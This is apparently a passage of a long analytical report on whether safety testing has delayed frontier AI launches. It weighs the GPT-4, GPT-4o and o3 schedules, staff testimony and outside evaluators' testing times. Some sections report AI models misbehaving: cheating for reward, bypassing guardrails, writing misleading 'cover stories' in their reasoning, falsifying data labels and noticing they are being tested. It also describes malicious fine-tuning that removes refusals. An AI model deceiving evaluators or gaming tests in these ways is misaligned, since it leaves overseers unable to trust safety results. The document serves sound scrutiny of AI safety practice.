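OpenAI's system card and launch page document months of safety work, but neither mentions an earlier launch date that the company gave up. The accounts from Labenz, Kokotajlo and Hagey, which concern the testing and the approvals, don't mention one either. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the model's safeguards, the company's monitoring and better safety results "made us feel that it is appropriate to proceed". This suggests that OpenAI's approval depended on the state of the safeguards, but the evidence would be stronger if he had described a time when OpenAI considered launching and decided that the safeguards weren't ready.

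ChatGPT's release in late November, roughly halfway through the period, makes it harder to tell whether safety work set GPT-4's launch date. Lowe said that feedback from ChatGPT users helped to refine GPT-4, and OpenAI used answers that those users had flagged as false to make the new model more accurate. This part of post-training couldn't have begun before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI could have launched GPT-4 without it, but the product would have been worse. ChatGPT's unexpected popularity probably also took up staff and chips that GPT-4 needed.

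A shortage of chips is another possible reason for the wait. On its launch page, OpenAI said that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use GPT-4 immediately, but with a usage cap, and developers had to join a waitlist. Rationing access this way let OpenAI launch in March despite the shortage. But if it had even fewer chips available in December or January, an earlier launch might have been too small to be worthwhile. OpenAI kept the model's size and hardware secret, so outsiders can't check how soon it could have served enough customers.

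The possible delay therefore ranges from nothing to about half a year, depending on what OpenAI would have been willing to sell.

| If, without the safety work, OpenAI would have | GPT-4 would have launched | Delay from safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Sold an early version that followed instructions but had few safeguards | In autumn 2022 | Roughly four to six months |
| Accepted the version that Microsoft used in Bing | Around 7 February 2023 | Five weeks |
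| Needed until March for accuracy, user feedback or chips | On 14 March 2023 | None |

The longest delay is possible because the early model was already useful. Labenz found it highly capable, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for programming, sales and customer support before launch. But many customers would have been less patient with its invented facts than OpenAI's staff were. A delay of about five weeks has more direct support, because Microsoft released the model in February and OpenAI reportedly thought that was too soon. Even then, OpenAI may have used the extra weeks mostly to improve the product.

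Safety work seems more likely than not to have delayed GPT-4's release. OpenAI's staff were worried about racing, the testers had found serious faults, and Microsoft was willing to launch sooner. This evidence doesn't show how long the delay was. The safety work took six months, and the common claim that OpenAI held GPT-4 back for that long depends on counting all of it as delay.

Anthropic has written that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 describes no such decision. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress, so the delay wasn't for testing or repairs. It began a public release in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. The length of this delay is also uncertain, because Anthropic was about a year old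 in spring 2022 and would have needed time to turn the model into a product.

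## What does the testimony of departing staff show about launch dates?

The claim that AI companies put products ahead of safety rests largely on statements by former employees. Jan Leike posted the best-known one on 17 May 2024, four days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o.

Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control future AI systems more capable than people. When OpenAI set up the team in 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

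### What Leike claimed, and how OpenAI replied

*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that it was sometimes short of compute, and that its research was getting harder. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years.

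These are claims about priorities and resources. Leike didn't name any launch that OpenAI had rushed or delayed. His team worked mainly on problems that later models would pose, so GPT-4o's launch probably didn't depend on its research. If OpenAI had taken chips from its product teams to keep its promise to Leike's team, GPT-4o might have launched later. His mention of "processes" comes closest to a claim about launches, since testing before release is one such process, but he didn't say which processes he meant.

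Sam Altman replied to Leike the same day, saying that he was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", as Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* recounts. A day later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer answer, saying the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They weren't sure when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, and added that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". In the longer text in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, they also promise rigorous testing and "world-class security", and concede that nobody has a proven playbook for building such systems.

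Altman and Brockman were writing about future, more capable models. They accepted in principle that safety could delay a release, which is a useful standard to hold them to, but they did not say that it had delayed one.

### What other former OpenAI staff could have seen

Other former employees have made claims that bear more directly on timing. How much weight each claim deserves depends partly on the person's job.

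| Former employee | Job | Left | What the job would have shown them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher at OpenAI | April 2024 | Company policy and how leaders treated safety staff |
| William Saunders | Alignment researcher at OpenAI | February 2024 | Safety research and internal security |
| Miles Brundage | Adviser to OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI | October 2024 | Preparation across the company |
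| Steven Adler | Head of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI | Announced in January 2025 | Tests that inform release decisions |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic | September 2026 | The first phase of development |

Kokotajlo's most specific claim, about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, was second-hand. His other evidence concerns staffing. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. About 16 were left by August 2024. He thought that people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

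Losing nearly half of these researchers would slow long-term safety research, but it may not have affected the next launch. Goldman notes that OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its current models, and some members of the old Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", which isn't evidence about launch dates either.

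Saunders testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said that it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He warned that the company might miss a dangerous capability in a future model. He also said that, for long periods, hundreds of engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

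His remark about rigour bears on launch dates. If OpenAI kept its dates and cut the testing, safety work did not set the date of at least some launches, although his written testimony doesn't identify those launches.

William Saunders had a limited view of those launches. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* (2024), he worked on the alignment team from 2021 to 2024, so he probably knew more about research than about release testing. He had also left before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and before it launched o1, the model he discussed in his testimony. A Sun Journal article about employees' complaints over GPT-4o's testing reports that he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work in a podcast interview, but his own observations must come from earlier models.

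When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that neither it nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. Like Leike's complaint, this is a judgement about preparation, and it doesn't identify a launch that came too soon.

Adler had the most relevant job. He led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, according to Lawfare's short biography, *Steven Adler*, so he is more likely than the others to have known how long testers needed and how long they got. His public statement on leaving was broader, and described the global race towards AGI as a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

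In April 2025, Adler argued in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, for a "minimum testing period" for frontier models, because he thought safety shouldn't put a developer behind its rivals. The proposal makes sense only if developers would otherwise test for less time than he thinks they should. Such a rule would make testing much more likely to set the launch date. In the invented schedule, a six-week minimum for testing the finished model would run from week 8 to week 14 and delay the launch by two weeks. Rivals would face the same minimum, so a careful developer would lose less by waiting. But a proposal for longer testing is weaker evidence than an account of a test that OpenAI cut short.

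### Coxon's departure from Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

The departing Anthropic researcher did not accuse the company of rushing a release. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal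 report, adds that he had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and found its efforts sincere. He concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated industry-wide slowdown.

This is mildly favourable evidence about Anthropic's launches, since Coxon had every reason to mention a compromise if he had seen one. But he had been there for only four months and worked on pretraining, not release tests, so he may not have been in a position to notice one.

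Other staff expressed similar fears. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and later wrote that AI companies were racing to build machines "much smarter than any human", according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe.

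Hubinger's statement shows that these fears aren't limited to people who resign. But it is weak evidence about launches, because someone can think the whole industry is moving too fast and still think their own employer tested its last model properly. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", and neither Coxon nor Hubinger pointed to a release that broke this promise.

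### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report, *AI employees sound alarm*, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Both companies had models far stronger than their public ones but had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

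The sources said that more capable models get better at cheating to win rewards during reinforcement learning, which can include bypassing safety guardrails. They also said that researchers rely on a model's written reasoning to detect dangerous behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story". Such a model could pass a safety test without being safe, so more testing of the same kind might not help much.

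OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. That delay may or may not have moved the launch, depending on how much slack the schedule had.

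In 2024, Leike and Saunders complained that products took priority over safety work, a problem that more compute, staff or testing time would presumably have helped. By late 2026, some staff doubted that anyone knew how to make the strongest models safe, although others thought the problems were fixable. The companies' leaders had also moved closer to their critics' views. Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace itself.

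These complaints have opposite implications for launch dates. If OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigour, as Saunders testified, safety work didn't set its launch dates. But if a model is otherwise ready and nobody can make it safe enough to release, safety is what delays the launch. The staff behind the Axios report were criticising their employers, but part of their account supports the employers' claim that safety can hold back a release.

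That support is limited, because developers always have unreleased models. A model that is months ahead of the public ones may be unreleased because its post-training is unfinished or because it costs too much to run. The sources' account suggests that safety was at least one obstacle, but a debate about whether to release a model is weaker evidence than a planned launch that didn't happen. Some employees also feared that executives would eventually choose profits over safety, in which case the models would launch anyway.

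### How far to trust the testimony

People who think a launch went well rarely resign over it, so the public hears mostly from those who disagree. Suppose each member of a 30-person team, about the size of OpenAI's long-term safety staff before the departures, has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the company is rushing. About three would be mistaken, and the chance that at least one would be is 96% ($1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$). A single critic is therefore weak evidence that the company is rushing, though several critics with different jobs are stronger evidence if they reached their views independently.

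Departing staff can also disagree with each other. Sutskever announced his departure in the same week as Leike and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have meant it or simply been polite to a company he helped found.

Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argues that the departures are evidence that OpenAI had stopped supporting work on controlling advanced AI. The company was arguably the best place in the world to do that work, so he reasons that people who took the danger seriously would leave only if it had lost the company's support. He finds it implausible that the team's work had become obsolete, because in that case Leike and Sutskever could have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable.

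This is a reasonable argument that Leike was sincere. It is less convincing about OpenAI, because a safety researcher might also leave for a company that seems more careful, as Coxon did when he joined Anthropic. Even if OpenAI's priorities had changed as much as Salib believes, that wouldn't show that any particular model launched too early.

Legal agreements make the testimony harder to interpret. In June 2024, Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, which he attached to his Senate testimony. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, and some feared retaliation. They asked the companies to drop any agreement that forbids "disparagement" over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they had already earned. DailyAI's *Senate probes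 OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024) reports that the following month, five senators demanded details of OpenAI's safety practices and employee agreements.

Such agreements keep some people quiet and push those who do speak towards generalities, because planned launch dates, test results and the objections raised at a release meeting are all likely to be confidential. A former employee takes less legal risk by criticising the company's culture than by publishing its schedule. Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower because he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss in private. Former staff would probably be vague whether or not something went wrong with a particular launch, so the lack of dates and model names in most of this testimony is weak evidence that nothing did.

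Anonymity lets people be more specific, but a reader of the Axios report can't tell whether a source ran the release tests or heard about them from a colleague. Still, the number of sources makes it unlikely that one angry employee invented the story. Later coverage adds much less. For instance, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* repeats the main claims from Axios, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

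Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which suggests he wasn't speaking for financial gain. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a direct competitor, but he criticised both companies. His critics allege that his exit was part of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would favour the largest developers. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice, including from people in AI safety. His admission that he had seen no compromise at Anthropic deserves extra weight because it weakened his own case.

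Company spokespeople, by contrast, can find out about the whole schedule, including chips, marketing and rivals, but they have strong reasons to describe it selectively. A company gains from appearing careful, especially before a stock market listing, which Fortune reports both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in September 2026. It can present a delay with several causes as a decision about safety, and say nothing about a launch that went ahead over its testers' objections. Altman's concession that Leike was right about how much remained to be done is more informative than a promise to accept delays, because the concession went against his interest.

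### Underfunded safety work can still delay a launch

Leike's complaint and the developers' claims can both be true, though they are often treated as contradictory. A lack of resources can even cause a delay.

In the invented schedule, post-training ends in week 8 and the final tests take one week. Suppose the company gives the testers only a fifth of the staff they need, so the same tests take five weeks and end in week 13. If managers insist on seeing the results before launch, the launch slips a week from its planned date in week 12, a delay that more money for safety would have avoided. The company could truthfully announce that it had delayed the launch for safety testing, even though the testers could fairly complain that it had neglected safety.

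If managers won't move the date, the testers have to drop a fifth of the tests, and safety work doesn't delay the launch even though it is just as underfunded. The same staff shortage leads to a late launch at a company that enforces its release gate and to incomplete testing at one that doesn't.

The two claims can also be about resources for different teams. OpenAI could have given Leike's research on future systems too few resources while giving the people testing GPT-4o enough staff and time, or it could have given both groups too little. His statement is consistent with either. To find out how OpenAI handled GPT-4o's testing, an outsider would need to know how much time the testers asked for, how much they got, and whether OpenAI was willing to move the launch date.

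## What happens to safety testing when the launch date is fixed first?

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, and the company's staff then had about a week to test it for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post reported this in July 2024, citing three people who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the new safety tests began. Some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the launch date, according to the Post's report, reprinted in the Sun Journal. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three sources.

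The party invitations prove little, because OpenAI could have cancelled the party. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post better evidence. Also speaking anonymously, he defended his team's work but confirmed that the schedule was tight. In April he had gone to company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

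To prepare for the short window, his team held dry runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and didn't want to repeat it.

The fallback plan is the most direct evidence that these tests didn't set the launch date. Under the plan, an alarming result would have changed which version OpenAI launched, but not the launch date. The tests could still have protected customers, so the plan doesn't show that OpenAI would have released a model that failed testing.

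The leaders may have picked a date in May partly to leave a week for testing, in which case the tests may have delayed the launch by up to a week. But the team member went to them because he saw that time would be tight, which suggests they hadn't planned the date around the tests.

The one-week figure covers only the tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a separate programme in which more than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, attacked successive versions of the model from early March to late June. About ten weeks of this work came before the launch, and about six weeks came after it, too late to have determined the launch date.

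The last phase of this programme tested GPT-4o's new voice mode, which OpenAI had held back. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* attributes the delay of the feature, then due in the autumn, to continuing safety tests. Safety work may therefore have delayed one feature but not the model.

### OpenAI's reply, and the senators' letter

OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It also said it had committed to allowing more time in future.

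Five senators led by Brian Schatz asked OpenAI in July 2024 how it would keep its public commitments on safety, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* (2024). These included a 2023 promise to the White House to test new models rigorously. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company applied "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports.

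The reply also mentioned the 100 outside experts, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). That figure shows how widely OpenAI consulted, but it doesn't address the complaint that the catastrophic-risk tests had too little time.

OpenAI and its critics may not disagree much about what happened. A team can run every test on its list, and in that sense cut no corners, but still leave too little time to interpret the results.

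### Days of testing for o3

The Financial Times reported a similar complaint on 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI launched its o3 model. Eight people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week.

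The newspaper's comparison with GPT-4's six months exaggerates the change. The six months covered much more than testing, while the "days" for o3 describe how long particular testers had. Some outside testers had longer. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card. METR reported three weeks, which matches if OpenAI counted working days.

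Even so, METR called this "a relatively short time" in remarks quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It said it had tried only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. If so, its results understated what o3 could do.

The Financial Times' sources also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept developing the model. According to The Decoder, a former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. For o3, outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, although METR's published work covers the early checkpoints.

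### Does automation explain the shorter tests?

OpenAI's main defence was that automated tests had made its safety work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, said OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Shorter testing could mean that the company did the same work faster, did less of it, or ran more of it alongside training.

Automation helps test for known dangers. Once a tester has found an attack that works, a developer can store it and try it on every later model in hours. In 2026, OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against attacks from earlier rounds of testing. Attacks found during GPT-4's six months of safety work could save time in testing every model since.

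New dangers are harder to find quickly. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person familiar with GPT-4's testing who said that it had revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. A library of old attacks doesn't help much with an ability that no earlier model had. The need for human judgement also limits how much time automation can save. If automation made everything except expert work instant, a 26-week programme could shrink to one week only if the expert work took no more than one week, or about 4% of the original time. Automation alone is therefore unlikely to cut testing from months to days.

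Part of the reduction in testing time probably comes from doing more work in parallel. For GPT-4o, dry runs and red-teaming of early checkpoints both moved work out of the final week. But early tests can't show that the finished model is safe to release.

OpenAI also appears to have done less testing. It had promised to fine-tune models for dangerous tasks, such as helping to develop biological weapons, to find out what a determined attacker might get from them. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly. That may justify leaving the tests out, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did the same tests faster.

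METR's experience with GPT-5 suggests that better methods don't necessarily shorten testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR also obtained OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. The evaluation still took three weeks, as long as METR's work on o3. METR seems to have used the better methods to check more, while OpenAI said it used automation partly to save time.

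### How long outside evaluators get

The clearest figures on testing time come from outside evaluators. These include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; SecureBio, which tests for biological risks; and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Most of the figures below are from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked. The figure for Astra is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

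| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 12 and 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
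| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline, partly because they mix evaluators who do different work. They do show that outsiders usually get somewhere between a few days and three weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and none of the evaluations in the table ran that long. (In the invented schedule, 20 business days for the final tests would run from week 8 to week 12 and delay nothing.)

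Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited time, access and information can make outside evaluations less rigorous. For example, Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo cited the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly judge the model's alignment. Better experiments would have taken significant time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. In *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, Claude Opus 4.6 is the only model it declined to assess.

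Apollo had three days with Astra, two of them with fast access and a view of the model's reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. But in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on Astra when OpenAI published the system card.

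More testing time wouldn't fix every gap. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. More time might have let METR repair the tasks. But METR also wanted to know whether future models would learn to hide misbehaviour from monitors, and it said ordinary testing before launch can't answer this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

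The dates also give some idea of whether outside tests delayed launches. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026, two weeks before its launch. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that model's launch. In both cases the launch had to wait for something else after the outside tests, which could have been fixes prompted by the findings, OpenAI's own review or something unrelated to safety.

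Outside evaluators can persuade a developer to wait, but they rarely have the power to require it. In late 2025, METR still had no formal arrangements that guaranteed it access to new models. The confidentiality agreement for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, although METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

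### Reports published after the launch

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. METR's own report on the model is dated 7 August. Until August, anyone who wanted to check OpenAI's testing had to rely on the company's brief statements.

Google similarly released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as an experimental model and published its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. The public could use the experimental model, so its release was a launch by the definition used here.

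A report published after launch doesn't prove that the tests were late, because staff may have finished testing before launch and written up the results afterwards. It is evidence of late testing only if it describes work done after the launch, as GPT-4o's does.

Practice in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day and corrected or extended it three times that month. One revision fixed the results of a misconfigured health test, and another explained the limits of the alignment tests more fully. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI issued a system card for a limited preview in June and promised more results for the general release. It later called the testing before the general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet". Meta seems to have been slower. It launched Muse Spark on 8 April, according to Axios, and Apollo dates its system-card assessment of the model to 26 May,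 nearly seven weeks later.

### Short testing and unsafe models

A short testing period doesn't make a model dangerous. Staff who complained about GPT-4o's schedule still expected the model to pass, and it did. OpenAI rated it low in three of four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. The company's rules at the time allowed it to launch any model rated medium or below.

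Rushed tests do leave more doubt after a clean result, and the doubt matters more as models become more capable. Suppose full testing catches 90% of dangerous models, rushed testing catches 50%, and neither raises false alarms. (These figures are invented.)

| Chance that the model is dangerous before testing | After passing full tests | After passing rushed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1% |
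| 20% | 2.4% | 11% |

A rushed test may leave an acceptable risk for a model like GPT-4o, which few people expected to be dangerous. It would be much harder to defend for a model like Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for hacking.

Short testing is better evidence about how a launch date was set than about whether the model is dangerous. If testing had set the date, the launch would have waited until the testers finished. When testers say they ran out of time, something else must have set the date, possibly another part of the safety work. Testing the finished model also can't delay a launch by longer than the tests take, unless they lead to repairs. If OpenAI tested a final version for a week and did the rest of its safety work during training, skipping those tests could have brought the launch forward by at most a week, assuming they led to no repairs.

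A short testing period doesn't prove that the launch date was fixed first, because a one-week test can still be the last task to finish. Complaints about time, unfinished tests and a fallback plan that protects the date are all stronger evidence, and GPT-4o's launch had at least the complaints and the fallback plan. The evidence for o3 is weaker. The Financial Times' sources described too little time and less thorough testing, but accounts of its report mention no fixed date or fallback plan.

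A tester's complaint about having too little time applies only to that tester's own work. Apollo had three days with Astra, but OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. If OpenAI's account is right, safety work may have delayed the launch even though Apollo, an outside evaluator, had too little time to reach a firm conclusion.

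## Have safety findings ever delayed, limited or cancelled a launch?

Since July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have postponed, restricted or cancelled at least five releases, citing safety as a reason. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and each case could be partly or entirely explained by something other than safety.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI normally runs its models on its own servers and does not release their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In 2025 it prepared an open-weight model, which anyone could download, run and modify, and planned to release it in June. On 10 June, Sam Altman postponed the release to "later this summer" because his researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Business Today's *OpenAI delays release of open-source AI model* (2025). Product work therefore caused the first month of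 delay.

OpenAI next planned to release the model in the week of 14 July. On Friday 11 July, Altman announced a delay because the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as Samaa TV reported. He didn't know how long this would take. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late.

Altman's reason for caution was that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". If OpenAI discovers a danger in a model on its own servers, it can add a classifier, ban users or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to a copy on somebody else's computer. The owner of that copy can also fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests. OpenAI therefore needed to know how dangerous the model would be after someone deliberately trained it to do harm.

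OpenAI published a study of this worst case along with the model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Wallace and colleagues did the harmful training themselves and called it malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the retrained models with OpenAI's o3 and with other companies' open-weight models on tests of dangerous capabilities.

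Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but the researchers judged that it didn't substantially advance what such models could do. They wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release it. An attacker with better data or more computing power might get more out of the model, so the true worst case could exceed the study's estimate. Still, the study was the kind of fine-tuning test that OpenAI had reportedly skipped for its newer models.

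OpenAI reported no fault that it had to fix. If safety work delayed this launch, it was because the tests took time, and OpenAI might have avoided the delay by starting them earlier. It isn't clear how much of the study took place during those three weeks.

The main rival explanation for the delay is competition from Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot introduced it in the same week as Altman's announcement, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Some observers suspected that OpenAI's model looked weak beside Kimi K2 and that the company wanted time to improve it. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, called the model's capabilities phenomenal, but his position gave him a reason to praise it.

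The length of the delay is more informative. Three weeks is enough for some extra post-training, but not for training a much larger model from scratch. Altman had also given a product reason for the June delay, so he didn't use safety to excuse every postponement, though that reason was flattering and being beaten by a rival would not have been. OpenAI might also have wanted to release the model close to GPT-5, which it launched two days later.

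OpenAI had planned the launch for a particular week, said it missed that week because of safety tests, and later published tests that matched its description. Safety work probably caused most of the three-week delay, though the timing of Kimi K2's release leaves some doubt.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

Comparing a launch with an abandoned plan is hard because plans change for many reasons. A finished model with two launch dates would help, if only the later launch had to wait for extra safeguards.

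GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI launched on 5 February 2026, comes close to being an example. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its hacking ability as High, making it the first model with that rating. Paying ChatGPT customers could use the model immediately in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Most developers had to wait for access through the API, which lets them build the model into their own software. OpenAI said at launch that it was still working to enable API access safely. General API access appears to have followed later in February, at most 23 days after launch.

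An API plausibly needs more safeguards than OpenAI's own products. OpenAI controls the account and the interface in Codex, but API requests come through another company's software, so OpenAI may know less about the person making them. Monitoring also works differently. Under OpenAI's plans for GPT-6 Astra, ChatGPT and Codex users might be able to review an action that the monitor had paused and then continue, while in the API the task would stop.

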